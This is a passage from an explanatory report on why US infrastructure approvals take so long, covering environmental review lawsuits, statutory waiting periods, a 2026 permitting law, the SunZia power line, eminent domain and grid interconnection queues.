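Some of these delays prevent mistakes. In January 2025 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Transportation Department over a rule on liquefied natural gas. Danko and colleagues report that officials had decided against a full impact statement without looking closely enough at public safety. In the 2018 Mountain Valley Pipeline case, one of the court's objections was that the Forest Service had not properly examined erosion and sediment. Later that year Virginia sued the pipeline's developer over more than 300 alleged environmental violations, many involving erosion and sediment, and the company settled for $2.15 million.

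Counting only the cases that agencies lose also misses the errors they avoid because they expect a judge to check their work. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the benefits of review are hard to show because they are largely problems that never arise. That is plausible but hard to test. Fear of judges leads agencies to study projects more carefully, but it also leads them to pad their studies.

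Supporters of review also argue that projects last longer if people have had a say in them. Bennon and Wilson found some indirect support for this. Once they accounted for litigation, projects in states with strict environmental laws were less likely to be cancelled than projects elsewhere. But they suggest this may instead be because public sponsors in those states know how easily opponents can intervene, and so put forward only projects that already have very strong political support.

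## Which waiting periods does the law fix, and how fast can the law change?

The length of a lawsuit depends on the parties and judges, but the law sets a minimum or maximum for some other waits. A *legal minimum* is a period that has to pass before anyone may act, such as the 30 days the public gets to comment on a draft water pollution permit. A deadline is the longest an agency may take, such as the two years allowed for an environmental impact statement. An agency with enough staff and good software could finish a study months before its deadline, but it couldn't close a 30-day comment period after a week.

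### Minimum waits and their exceptions

| What has to wait | Legal minimum | Law | Who can shorten it, and on what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal air pollution rule, for public comment | 30 days | Clean Air Act | The agency, for good cause |
| A new federal rule, before it takes effect | 30 days after publication | Administrative Procedure Act | The agency, for good cause |
| A major federal rule, before it takes effect | 60 days | Congressional Review Act | The agency, for good cause, or the president, for reasons such as an emergency or national security |
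| A large merger | 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer | Hart-Scott-Rodino Act | The antitrust agencies, by ending the wait early |
| A large government arms sale abroad, after formal notice to Congress | 15 days for NATO members and a few other allies, 30 days for most countries | Arms Export Control Act | The president, by declaring an emergency |
| A project in the European Union, for comment on its environmental report | 30 days | Environmental Impact Assessment Directive | A national government, by exempting the project in exceptional cases |
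| A national technical regulation in the European Union | Three months after notice to the European Commission | Single Market Transparency Directive | The national government, for urgent reasons such as a threat to public health |

These periods are short compared with the total wait. Thirty days is about 3 percent of the 2.5 years that agencies typically took from a notice of intent to a decision in 2021 to 2024. Some minimums can also be abolished without a vote in Congress. The Council on Environmental Quality's regulations required a 30-day pause between a final impact statement and the decision, and the council withdrew those regulations in 2025.

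A good argument may still persuade whoever can grant an exception, and agencies often grant themselves one. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal for comment. They usually cited good cause, which requires showing that the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The agency may have to defend that claim again in court, where a judge who disagrees can strike down the rule.

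The antitrust agencies have more freedom, and can refuse all requests to shorten a merger's waiting period. In February 2021 they stopped ending these periods early, and they did not resume until 2025. In between, even a company with a harmless merger and excellent lawyers had to wait the full period.

For arms sales, the emergency exception can save much more time than the 30-day wait. The State Department usually consults senior members of the foreign affairs committees before it formally notifies Congress, and they can hold up a sale for months, although no law gives them that time. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency over Iran and pushed through 22 arms deals with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8 billion. Lawmakers had been blocking some of these deals since the previous year. Congress voted to stop the sales, but President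 Trump vetoed its resolutions.

### Deadlines in the 2026 permitting Act

A legislature can change both minimum waiting periods and deadlines. Congress did so on a large scale in the 2026 permitting Act, formally the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The House accepted the Senate's version without amendment, so descriptions of the Senate-passed bill also apply to the law.

| Step | Time allowed |
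|---|---|
| The agency points out gaps in an application | 60 days |
| The agency completes an environmental assessment | One year |
| The agency completes an environmental impact statement | Two years |
| Agencies that took part in the review decide on remaining permits | 90 days after the review |
| Other agencies decide | 120 days after the review |
| Opponents challenge the approval | 150 days after it becomes public |
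| The agency corrects a study that a court found faulty | 180 days |

*BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), from the law firm Sheppard, explains that Congress kept the one- and two-year limits from 2023, added the deadlines for later decisions, and changed when the limits start. They can now start as soon as an application is complete, so an agency has less room to do the work before its time limit begins.

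An agency that took 60 days to check the application, two years to prepare the impact statement and 90 days to decide would finish in about 2.4 years. The recent median is 2.5 years, although that median leaves out work before the notice of intent. The 90-day limit for decisions is also close to the recent median of 2.8 months. If agencies keep to the limits, the slowest projects should save the most time.

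Whether agencies meet their review deadlines depends partly on the consequences of missing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress* notes that since 2023 developers have been able to ask a court to enforce these deadlines. Agencies that miss publication deadlines now also face travel restrictions and requirements on how they allocate work, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). However, an agency that misses a deadline still does not have to approve the project.

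States face a harsher rule when they decide whether to certify that a project meets water quality requirements. A state that fails to act within a fixed period loses its authority to grant or deny the certification. Some states avoided this by asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit, which restarted the period. Sheppard reports that a rule announced by the Environmental Protection Agency on 2 December 2026 stops the practice.

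Officials may find similar ways around the new deadlines. For wind, solar and storage projects that need a right of way across federal land, officials have 30 days to determine whether an application is complete, then another 30 to decide on it or defer the decision with a written list of next steps. Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) warns that local staff could still stall a project by deferring. Agencies may also lack the staff, such as biologists, to do the work on time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argued before the House vote that Congress also had to fund enough agency capacity to do permitting well.

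Removing the review saves more time than limiting it. The Act exempts many federal loans and grants to private parties, Army Corps water projects costing less than $50 million, and repairs that don't expand existing pipelines much. Where a review is still required, the agency can consider fewer alternatives, because each alternative now has to fit the developer's goals.

Congress also limited public comment. Greenberg Traurig notes that the initial comment period on an impact statement may last at most 75 days, and that agencies do not have to seek comment on the draft. An agency could choose a much shorter comment period.

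### Lawsuits and issued permits under the Act

Shortening the deadline for most NEPA challenges from six years to 150 days may not prevent many suits. The Breakthrough Journal's *Two Permitting Bills Are Better Than One for America's Forests*, which supported the bill, notes that most challengers already sued within about that time. Cox, Castle & Nicholson expect the main benefit to be in financing, because the six-year window left lenders in doubt. For a lender who insists on certainty, the 150 days are in effect a legal minimum wait. No single official can shorten it, since any eligible opponent may sue on the last day.

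NEPA cases now go directly to a federal appeals court, usually the one for the region where the project is located. New cases will skip the trial court, where the Smokey Project's opponents waited almost three and a half years for a first ruling. But appeals judges will also need time, and may take longer if many more cases arrive. Only people who allege direct harm and raised the issue in detailed comments can bring a NEPA claim. This gives opponents a reason to write longer comments earlier, which software makes easier, and leaves the agency with more to read before its deadline.

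If the court finds a study inadequate, it has to leave the approval in force while the agency corrects the study, and the developer may keep building. A judge could no longer halt a project like Smokey for 13 months over an inadequate study alone. A breach of historic preservation law, the ground for the injunction against the R-Project, would not be enough in a new case either. According to Cox, Castle & Nicholson, a judge can still issue a preliminary injunction for a likely violation of another federal law. The firm expects opponents to turn to the laws on endangered species and federal land, where the limits on remedies do not apply. The Mountain Valley Pipeline lost two findings under endangered species law, so a similar project would still be vulnerable.

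The Act also generally stops agencies from revoking or reopening a private project's permits once the project has every federal authorization it needs, according to Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026). The trade magazine Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* lists exceptions for fraud, violations of law and immediate threats to health, safety or the environment. Applicants who believe a discriminatory policy is delaying them can sue. That could help wind and solar developers if another interior secretary insists on approving their projects personally, although they would have to wait for a court to rule.

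### The case for and against the Act

Unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups supported the Act, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright claimed that permitting was holding up more than a trillion dollars' worth of projects, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. That total is a poor guide to how much time the Act will save, because some of the projects may also be waiting for equipment or a grid connection. Clean energy groups argued more narrowly that companies need predictable rules to invest. The Act's protection of issued permits fits that argument, since lenders care whether a permit will survive the next election.

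Opponents considered that protection one of the worst parts of the bill. Some Democrats feared that the Trump administration would approve oil and gas projects, keep blocking renewable ones, and leave its successors unable to undo the result. Steve Vladeck, a law professor who writes about the Supreme Court, shared this concern about successors in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*. He welcomed the bill's reforms to power line planning but objected to its sharp limits on courts' power to review unlawful decisions. Representative Jared Huffman called the bill "the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history".

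Both sides could be right about the limits on courts. Agencies win most NEPA cases, so stopping work during a suit often delays a lawful project needlessly. In the cases they lose, however, a developer may now finish clearing a forest before the agency has studied the damage, and a corrected study would then come too late to change much.

### Sixty-four days, after years of talks

Four senators, two from each party, published the Act's text on 30 September 2026, and President Trump signed the final version 64 days later, on 3 December.

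| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September to 9 November | 40 | Congress is away for the midterm elections, and the sponsors negotiate changes |
| 9 to 19 November | 10 | The Senate takes up the bill and passes it 62–33 |
| 19 November to 1 December | 12 | The House receives the bill and passes it 249–176 |
| 1 to 3 December | 2 | The bill goes to the president, who signs it |

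The sponsors saved time by using a bill that the House had already passed. According to LegiList's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, the bill began as a measure to exempt some damages for sexual abuse from income tax and passed the House in April. The Senate added the permitting text, and the House then only had to agree to the Senate's changes. Vladeck complained that the bill had reached the Senate floor without a hearing, a markup or a committee report.

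Agreeing on the text took up to 21 months, counting from the first talks. Negotiations began early in the Congress that first met in January 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026). President Trump's policies on renewable energy complicated the talks and were still in dispute when the text came out. According to R Street, a free-market think tank, the previous Congress had nearly adopted another large permitting bill. The House passed its own version, the SPEED Act, in December 2025. Most of those 21 months probably went on deliberation rather than on drafting the 417-page bill, which software could do in a day.

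Congress also has legal minimum waiting periods, though they are short. In the Senate, a vote to end debate normally has to wait until the second day after the request, and up to 30 hours of further debate can follow. Senators can skip these waits only if none of them objects. House rules generally require 72 hours between publishing a bill and voting on it, but a majority can waive this requirement. The president has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, and Trump signed the bill on the day it reached him.

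Political pressure probably shortened the final stage. Democrats had just won control of both chambers starting in January, and many who voted no wanted to wait until then to negotiate a better deal, so supporters had a reason to finish before the majority changed. In 2023, with the country days from default, the Fiscal Responsibility Act went from published text to signature in six days.

Agencies may take months to change their practice after a bill is signed. As introduced, the bill gave each agency 180 days after enactment to revise its NEPA procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). On that schedule, agencies would have until 1 June 2027, so revising their procedures could take almost three times as long as getting the bill from publication to signature.

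## Why can a power line take longer to approve than to build?

Most deadlines in the 2026 permitting Act bind federal agencies. A long power line also needs the consent of states, counties and landowners along its route, and any of them may take longer than a federal review or refuse.

The developer of a power plant usually deals with one state, one county and a handful of landowners, and can look for another site if they refuse. A power line has to be continuous, because a 500-mile line with a one-mile gap delivers no electricity. Its developer can go around an objector, but the detour crosses somebody else's land and may need a new environmental study.

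The SunZia line carries wind power about 550 miles from central New Mexico to Arizona, through 12 counties. The Bureau of Land Management's *Record of Decision* (2023) lists 21 other bodies that cooperated in the latest federal review, including two army installations, two state land departments and the small city of Belen. Most could only advise, but some controlled land that the line might need. The bureau manages the land along about 174 miles of the route, and it said it would not allow construction there until the developer had permission for the rest of the route.

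States also argue about who pays. Suppose a $3 billion line saves electricity customers $4 billion in the state at one end, $2 billion in the state at the other, and nothing in the state between them. The line is worth building, but the middle state loses $1 billion if the three split the cost equally. Charging each state in proportion to its savings would be fairer, but each would then have a reason to understate its savings. SunZia largely avoided this dispute because its owner, Pattern Energy, also built the wind farm and planned to recover the cost from the buyers of the power.

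### SunZia year by year

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006 | SouthWestern Power Group presents the first plans |
| 2008 | The developer applies in September to cross federal land |
| 2009 | The Bureau of Land Management begins its environmental review in May |
| 2010 | The bureau studies routes through Fort Bliss, an army base, which refuses to allow them |
| 2011 | The Defense Department accepts the bureau's preferred route if part of it moves north |
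| 2012 | The bureau publishes a draft statement, and the Defense Department withdraws its support |
| 2013 | The bureau publishes the final statement |
| 2014 | The two sides agree to bury five miles of the line |
| 2015 | The bureau approves the line in January |
| 2016 | Arizona approves it in February, and the bureau grants the right of way in September |
| 2017 | The developer and the Defense Department start new talks about the route |
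| 2018 | New Mexico rejects the line's location in September |
| 2019 | Talks with the Defense Department continue |
| 2020 | The developer applies for a different route |
| 2021 | A second federal review begins in June |
| 2022 | Pattern Energy buys the project in July, and Arizona approves the changes in November |
| 2023 | The bureau approves the new route in May, and construction starts in September |
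| 2024 | Native American tribes and conservation groups sue in January |
| 2025 | An appeals court revives their suit, and the owner energizes the line |
| 2026 | The line and its wind farm enter full operation in June |

The military caused the longest disputes. It tests missiles and drones at very low altitude at White Sands Missile Range in southern New Mexico, and the range's commanders did not want tall towers near the flight paths. The Bureau of Land Management's *Notice of Availability of the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2013) describes how officials moved the preferred route further from the range after comments on the draft, but the dispute continued.

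A technical study helped break the deadlock. In September 2013, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico senator who supported the line, asked the Defense Department to have MIT Lincoln Laboratory examine the conflict. The laboratory finished in March 2014, and the agreement to bury five miles of the line followed in May, according to his office's *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*. But three years later the route was still not settled, even though the approval had taken more than five years to get. The developer was back in talks with the Defense Department, which was concerned about testing new weapons.

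The final route runs through the Sevilleta National Wildlife Refuge, alongside existing power lines. In 2013 the bureau had ruled out the refuge because its land deed prohibited commercial use, without considering whether SunZia could share the strips of land those lines already occupied. Better planning might therefore have produced this part of the route years earlier. Another part of the route follows the Western Spirit line, which had not yet been built in 2013.

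The developer also had to win over conservation groups, who worried about the danger to sandhill cranes. It studied the birds, moved the line to reduce the risk and agreed to light the line so the cranes could see it. It also bought an old farm and gave the land and its water rights to a wildlife refuge. Without these concessions, a persuasive argument might not have been enough.

New Mexico's Public Regulation Commission voted 4–0 against the line's location on 5 September 2018. Mondaq's *New Mexico Public Regulation Commission Denies SunZia's Proposed $2 Billion High-Voltage Transmission* (2018) reports that the application had not described the route precisely enough or shown that it complied with land use rules. Sieg (2018) adds that the commission lacked the information to judge the environmental effects. The refusal may have delayed the project little. The developer was already discussing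 a new route with the Defense Department, so even if the commission had approved the old route, the developer might soon have needed a new approval.

Some later steps overlapped too. After the owner switched the design to direct current, the western grid's reliability body had to study the line again. SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026) shows that this study ran from July 2022 to May 2023, ending six days after the federal decision. Without it, construction would probably have started no more than a few days earlier. Western Resource Advocates (2022) and Albuquerque Business First's *After key approvals, construction on massive wind farm on pace to begin* (2022) describe state approvals in November 2022, months before the federal one.

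The tribes' lawsuit did not stop construction. They argued that the Interior Department had not properly consulted them about whether Arizona's San Pedro Valley, which the line crosses, was a protected historic property. A trial court dismissed the case. In May 2025 the Ninth Circuit sent it back to the trial court to continue, in *Tohono O'Odham Nation v. United States Department of the Interior*. By then the builders had finished work in the valley, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *Appeals court revives Native American challenge to $10B SunZia energy transmission project*.

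### Fifteen years before construction

From the federal application in September 2008 to the start of construction in September 2023, SunZia took 15 years. Construction and testing took another two years and nine months. The share before construction was therefore

15 / 17.75 ≈ 85%

Counting from the first plans in 2006, about 86 percent of the project's time passed before construction began. By Amdahl's law, even instant construction would have made the project less than 1.2 times as fast. The construction period also covers a wind farm of 916 turbines, which is more than three times the size of either of the next two largest in the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After nearly two decades, this massive New Mexico wind project* (2026). The line itself was live in 2025.

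Federal review took roughly half of the 15 years. From notice of intent to decision, the first review took about 5.7 years and the second about 1.9. In the 6.4 years between the first decision and the start of the second review, the developer obtained other permits, argued with the Defense Department and redesigned the route. The federal statistics on environmental review, which stop at the final statement, would cover less than six of the 15 years.

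No one can say exactly how much earlier SunZia would have opened with faster approvals. The line needed a wind farm to supply it and customers to buy the power, and Pattern did not buy the project until 2022. If the line had been approved in 2010, it might still have waited years for finance.

SunZia is an extreme case, so its 85 percent is a poor estimate for an ordinary line. Few routes pass near the country's largest missile range, and few developers go through two full federal reviews. But SunZia was finished, and many lines with similar problems never are. *Breaking Transmission Line News SunZia Nears the Finish Line*, in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, describes SunZia as unusual for succeeding despite the usual difficulties. The stalled R-Project in Nebraska is only 226 miles long (Owens, 2026, *Judge Blocks Nebraska Power Permit's Emergency Use*).

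Texas shows that American power lines can be completed faster. In 2008 its utility commission chose a set of lines to connect windy areas with cities, and by early 2014 companies had built about 3,600 miles of them. The lines stayed within one state, crossed mostly private land and had one main regulator, which spread the cost across all customers on the Texas grid. The general lesson from SunZia is the danger of needing many separate consents for one continuous route, which even a long line can avoid.

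### SuedLink and a Chinese line

| | SunZia | SuedLink | Changji–Guquan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Germany | China |
| Length | 550 miles | About 435 miles | About 2,050 miles |
| Start date used here | Application, September 2008 | Law listing the line as needed, July 2013 | Central government approval, December 2015 |
| Construction starts | September 2023 | September 2023 | January 2016 |
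| Opening | June 2026 | Planned for 2028 | September 2019 |

SuedLink will carry wind power from northern Germany to the industrial south. In early 2014 the grid companies TenneT and TransnetBW proposed an overhead route. Residents campaigned against the pylons, and the state government of Bavaria opposed the line. In 2015 the federal government responded by giving priority to underground cables, and the companies had to plan the route again. The planned opening slipped from 2022 to 2028. Burying the line removed the main visual objection but raised the cost, and farmers feared that the cables would damage their soil. When construction began in 2023, with a tunnel under the river Elbe, most of the route still lacked final approval.

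Germany had already centralised much of the process. A 2011 law let a federal agency, rather than each state, approve lines that cross state borders, and lawsuits go straight to the highest administrative court. SuedLink still took ten years from the law to first construction. Central authority did not help much while politicians were still deciding what kind of line they wanted.

The Changji–Guquan line runs from Xinjiang in the far west of China to Anhui in the east at 1,100 kilovolts, the highest voltage of any line when it opened. The state-owned grid company State Grid began construction within about a month of Beijing's approval. Construction took three years and eight months, nearly a year longer than SunZia's, for a line almost four times as long. Counting from formal approval makes China's process look faster than it was, because it leaves out the route studies and talks between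 provinces that came earlier.

Land rights explain part of the difference. Village collectives own most rural land in China, and households have rights to use it. Builders pay compensation for tower sites and damaged crops, but a household has little chance of stopping a line that the central government wants. A German or American landowner can make the builder go to court. Chinese residents do protest against local projects, but they can't vote out the government or rely on independent courts to stop them.

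Owning a grid company does not necessarily give a state the power to overrule objectors. The Dutch state owned TenneT while SuedLink was in planning, and the state of Baden-Württemberg and its local districts own most of TransnetBW's parent company, but none of these owners could order Bavarians to accept a line. In China, the government owns the builder and can also overrule most objectors. This creates a risk that it will push through a line before there is enough demand for it. Several of China's longest lines ran well below capacity in their first years.

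### The last landowner on the route

Suppose a developer has signed agreements with 99 of the 100 landowners on a route. The line would lower the value of the last owner's farm by $20,000, while going around the farm would cost $3 million. The owner can demand almost $3 million, and paying would still be cheaper for the developer than building the detour. If all 100 owners expect this, each has a reason to sign last, and the talks may stall before anyone signs.

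A developer that negotiates skillfully can weaken the last owner's bargaining position. It might buy options on two routes, which give it the right but not the obligation to use the land, though this costs more at the outset. Or it might promise every early signer the same price that any later one gets, so that paying the last owner a high price would mean paying everyone that much. Neither method helps with a family that doesn't want the line at any plausible price.

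*Eminent domain* limits what an owner can demand. The state allows the developer to take the land, or more often a permanent right to use a strip of it, and a court sets the payment if the developer and owner can't agree. Courts normally award the loss in market value, which is $20,000 in the example. Because owners know this, most settle before a trial. Those who go to court can dispute the payment or argue that the line does not serve a public use. A dispute over the right to take the land can delay construction, but a dispute over payment need not, because many states let the developer onto the land before the court has settled the price.

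Forcing landowners to sell at market value can save time on one project but make later ones slower or more expensive. Market value doesn't reflect how much a family may care about a farm it has owned for generations, and people forced to sell often resent it. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed a Connecticut city to take homes for a private redevelopment scheme, and more than 40 states responded by tightening their laws. In 2022 Missouri, where farmers had fought a long power line for years, required developers of some later lines to pay 150 percent of market value for farmland.

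Eminent domain under state law doesn't extend to federal land. When Fort Bliss refused to let the SunZia power line cross the base, the developer could only persuade the army or reroute the line.

### When Washington can overrule a state

States have controlled the routes of power lines since the early days of the grid. Congress made a limited exception in 2005. The Energy Department could designate areas that badly needed lines as national corridors, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could approve a line there if a state had withheld approval for more than a year. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC could not step in when a state had refused a line outright, because a refusal did not count as "withholding" approval. Another court annulled the first two corridors in 2011.

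The infrastructure law of 2021 closed the first gap by letting FERC also act when a state refuses a project. Jon Wellinghoff, a former FERC chairman, thought the change would make a real difference. But in S&P Global's *Infrastructure bill aims to solve piece of US transmission puzzle*, Tony Clark, a former commissioner, predicted "a nightmare scenario for FERC" in which it would have to let a developer take private land that a state had refused to condemn, while opponents fought the project at the federal level. FERC took until May 2024 to finish its rules for using the new power.

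A month later, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opposed FERC nominees from his own party because they would not resist what he called a power grab. One of the proposed corridors ran through Missouri, according to Axios' *New wrinkle emerges in electricity transmission permitting debate* (2024).

The 2026 Act goes further and removes the requirement that a line be in a national corridor. Contractor notes that states still have a set period to decide before the federal process can begin. Hayes (2026), in *America Needs Permitting Reform, Not a Federal Power Grab*, objects that FERC could overrule a state, order a line built and make the state's residents help pay for it. He argues that states already approve lines when the evidence shows a need. They often do, but a state regulator has little reason to count benefits to customers in the next state, which is the main argument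 for giving the final decision to a federal body.

Landowners object for a different reason, which is that they may find it easier to influence a state commission than one in Washington, and a federal permit can give its holder the power to take their land. Mondaq's *Bipartisan Senate Committee Leaders Release Permitting Reform Text* (2026) explains that tribes may also have less time to respond. Some environmental groups accept this part of the Act. WOKV reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council supported the power line provisions but opposed the Act because of its changes to environmental law.

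The new power will save time only where a state is holding up the line. With it, FERC could have overruled New Mexico in 2018, but SunZia's developer would still have had to satisfy the Defense Department and get permission to cross the wildlife refuge. FERC has for decades been able to approve routes for interstate gas pipelines over a state's objections, and its approval lets the company take private land. The Mountain Valley Pipeline had both advantages but still opened more than five years late because courts threw out other federal permits.

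## How long is the wait for a grid connection?

A new power plant's output could overload lines and transformers many miles away. Before the plant can connect, even to a line right beside it, the grid's operator works out what needs strengthening and who should pay. The *interconnection queue* is the list of power plants, and increasingly of large power users, waiting for this study and for permission to connect. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator runs the queue. PJM, the largest of these operators, serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

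Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025), in *Queued Up*, a yearly survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describe the process for a power plant.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | The developer applies, pays a deposit and joins the queue |
| Impact studies | The operator simulates the plant's effect on the grid and looks for equipment that would overload |
| Assignment of costs | The operator estimates the price of the necessary upgrades and tells the developer what to pay |
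| Agreement | The two sides sign a contract on costs and operating terms |
| Construction | The grid company builds the upgrades and the developer builds the plant |
| Operation | The plant starts selling power |

Developers can withdraw at any point, and most do.

### Why one withdrawal affects the others

Suppose three 100-megawatt plants, A, B and C, apply in that order to connect in an area where the lines have room for another 150 megawatts. Plant A fits but plant B does not, so plant B's owner has to pay for a $30 million upgrade that adds room for 200 megawatts. Plant C then fits too, and its owner pays nothing.

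If B withdraws, the $30 million bill for the upgrade passes to C's owner, because A and C together need 200 megawatts. The operator has to redo C's study to establish this, and then the studies of any plants behind C. If C's owner can't afford the upgrade and also withdraws, the plants further back need another study.

The later a developer withdraws, the more finished work the operator may have to repeat. Of the 2024 withdrawals whose stage Rand and colleagues knew, more than a third came during or after the last detailed study. Developers have a reason to apply for more sites than they will use, since an application may be the only way to find out what a connection would cost.

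### From 22 months to more than five years

The laboratory's figures for the median wait have risen steeply.

| | 2007 or 2008 | Plants opened in 2015 | Plants opened in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to operation | 22 months (2008) | 36 months | 55 months |
| Agreement to operation | 11 months (2007) | 19 months | 35 months |

For plants that opened in 2025, the wait from request to operation exceeded five years in the regions with data, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's July 2026 update. Developers who signed a connection agreement in 2025 had typically waited well over three years for it. The two figures cover mostly different projects, because developers of plants that opened in 2025 had usually signed their agreements some years earlier. If a developer waited three years to sign in 2025 and needs another 35 months to start operating,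 the plant will open about six years after the request.

More than half of the plants in the 2024 sample used to measure the full wait were in Texas, where studies are faster, so the typical wait elsewhere was probably longer than 55 months. The figures for the time after an agreement cover only 1,161 projects.

These medians also leave out unfinished projects. By the end of 2025, only 13 percent of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was running, and they had withdrawn 75 percent. Some of the withdrawn projects never had a serious chance, and others lacked land, permits or a buyer for their power, so the queue does not explain every withdrawal. More than 40 percent of projects withdraw even after the studies are over and they have signed an agreement.

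### How much of the wait is study time?

Between 2008 and 2024, the median wait from request to operation grew by 33 months. The wait from agreement to operation grew by 24 months over almost the same period. Taken at face value, nearly three-quarters of the increase came after the studies had ended. The two samples differ too much to trust that exact share, but slow studies clearly don't explain the whole increase.

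In California, the typical solar plant completed since 2018 started operating more than four years after signing its grid connection agreement. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to delays in buying equipment, selling the power, getting permits and completing transmission lines. PJM's *Generation Interconnection* (2025) reports that developers in its region held signed agreements for about 46 gigawatts, roughly the output of 46 large nuclear reactors, but that permitting, siting and supply chains were delaying many of the projects. PJM has an interest in blaming others because its slow queue has drawn heavy criticism, but Rand and colleagues' figures give its account some support.

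PJM also ran a one-time fast track for projects it considered close to ready, and promised to study them up to 18 months sooner. Even with the quicker studies, PJM expects the projects it chose in 2025 to start operating in 2030 and 2031, five or six years later.

Suppose a plant waits 35 months for its agreement, close to the average outside Texas since 2010, and another 35 months to open, the 2024 median. Instant studies would at best halve the total, from 70 months to 35. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because developers use the study period to secure land, permits and customers, and some of that work would delay the project if the studies took no time.

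### Studying projects in groups

Many operators used to study requests one at a time in order of arrival. In 2023 FERC issued Order 2023, which required them to study requests in groups. The order also raised deposits, penalized withdrawals, and required developers to control 90 percent of their site before applying. Operators that finish studies late can face fines.

In the earlier example, a group study would split the $30 million upgrade three ways, so each owner would pay $10 million. If B left, A and C would still need the upgrade and pay $15 million each. If C then left too, A would need no upgrade. Grouping replaces three studies with one, but a withdrawal still changes what the others pay and can force a restudy. The deposits and site rules are meant to keep out the developers most likely to leave.

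Queues have shrunk since the order. The national total fell from a peak of almost 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 at the end of 2025. California's queue fell by half in three years, to 182 gigawatts in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). But in July 2025 Congress sped up the end of tax credits for renewable energy, which gave solar and wind developers a separate reason to withdraw. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026), from the laboratory's data partner, attributes the many withdrawals in late 2025 partly to that law and partly to deadlines at two operators for developers in very large groups to decide whether to continue.

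Signed agreements are better evidence of progress. Four operators, including those in California and Texas, signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025. The laboratory still considers it too early to judge the order's full effect.

In October 2026 a FERC official said that connecting a power plant could now take as little as 375 days, and about two years or more in the worst case, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). PJM promises agreements within one to two years. Such figures can exclude the wait to enter a study. In 2022 PJM stopped reviewing new requests until 2026 while it worked through its backlog, so a developer who was ready in 2023 could wait about three years for the faster process to begin.

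Group studies mainly shorten the time before the agreement. The developer still has to wait for equipment and construction.

### Connecting first and limiting output later

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, lets new plants connect once their local connections are ready, without waiting for upgrades to the wider network. Under this "connect and manage" rule, ERCOT orders some plants to produce less when the lines are full.

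Under this rule, A, B and C could all connect without the $30 million upgrade. On a sunny afternoon when they could together produce 300 megawatts, they could sell only 150. The developers would start earlier, but their income would be less certain, which may worry their lenders.

Since 2010, developers in Texas have waited about 23 months on average from request to agreement. Several other operators also offer a limited service, in which a plant delivers power only when the lines have room, but developers who chose it waited about 35 months, only slightly less than for a full connection. The waits are probably similar because operators outside Texas study both services in much the same way and often assign similar upgrade costs. pv magazine attributes this explanation to Tyler Norris and Dalia Patino-Echeverri, then both at Duke University. An operator that wants to save as much time as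 Texas probably has to drop the upgrade requirement.

Developers in Texas also complete a larger share of the capacity they propose. About 22 percent of the capacity requested there between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024, compared with 13 percent nationally. Strong demand and easier permitting may account for part of that gap.

Under the Texas rule, developers don't have to wait for network upgrades, but they still need almost two years to reach the agreement, and then they have to build the plant. The rule also only postpones the need for new lines, because each plant that joins a crowded area reduces how much power the others can sell.

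A few developers can avoid most of the queue by taking over an existing connection. The Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, which its owner is preparing to restart, is using connection rights from a solar plant. This works only where someone is willing to give up a suitable connection.

### Automating the studies

Software should be able to greatly speed up simulating power flows and writing up the results. Many grid operators are adopting automation and AI for this work, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM has a multiyear project with Google and Tapestry, a grid software venture of Google's parent company, and has also hired more staff.

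PJM's account of the project doesn't give study times from before and after the software was introduced, so it doesn't show how much time the software has saved. Comparing this year's studies with those of 2022 wouldn't isolate the software's effect either, because Order 2023, extra staff and shorter queues changed the work at the same time. A fair trial would run the same group of requests through the old and new methods, then compare the time taken and the upgrades identified.

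Fast software could also discourage speculative requests. Developers who could get a reliable cost estimate for fifty sites in an afternoon would have less reason to file them, so fewer withdrawals would disrupt the queue. Restudies would also cause less delay if each took a day. But developers would still need time to decide whether to pay the next deposit, and the operator may have to give them a fixed period to do so. Building the upgrades would still take time too, since large transformers can take years to arrive.

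### Data centres join the queue

For two decades American electricity demand barely grew, so grid operators had little need for special rules on large new customers. A single data centre can now use as much power as a small city. The operator has to check whether the lines can deliver that much power and whether there are enough power plants to supply it.

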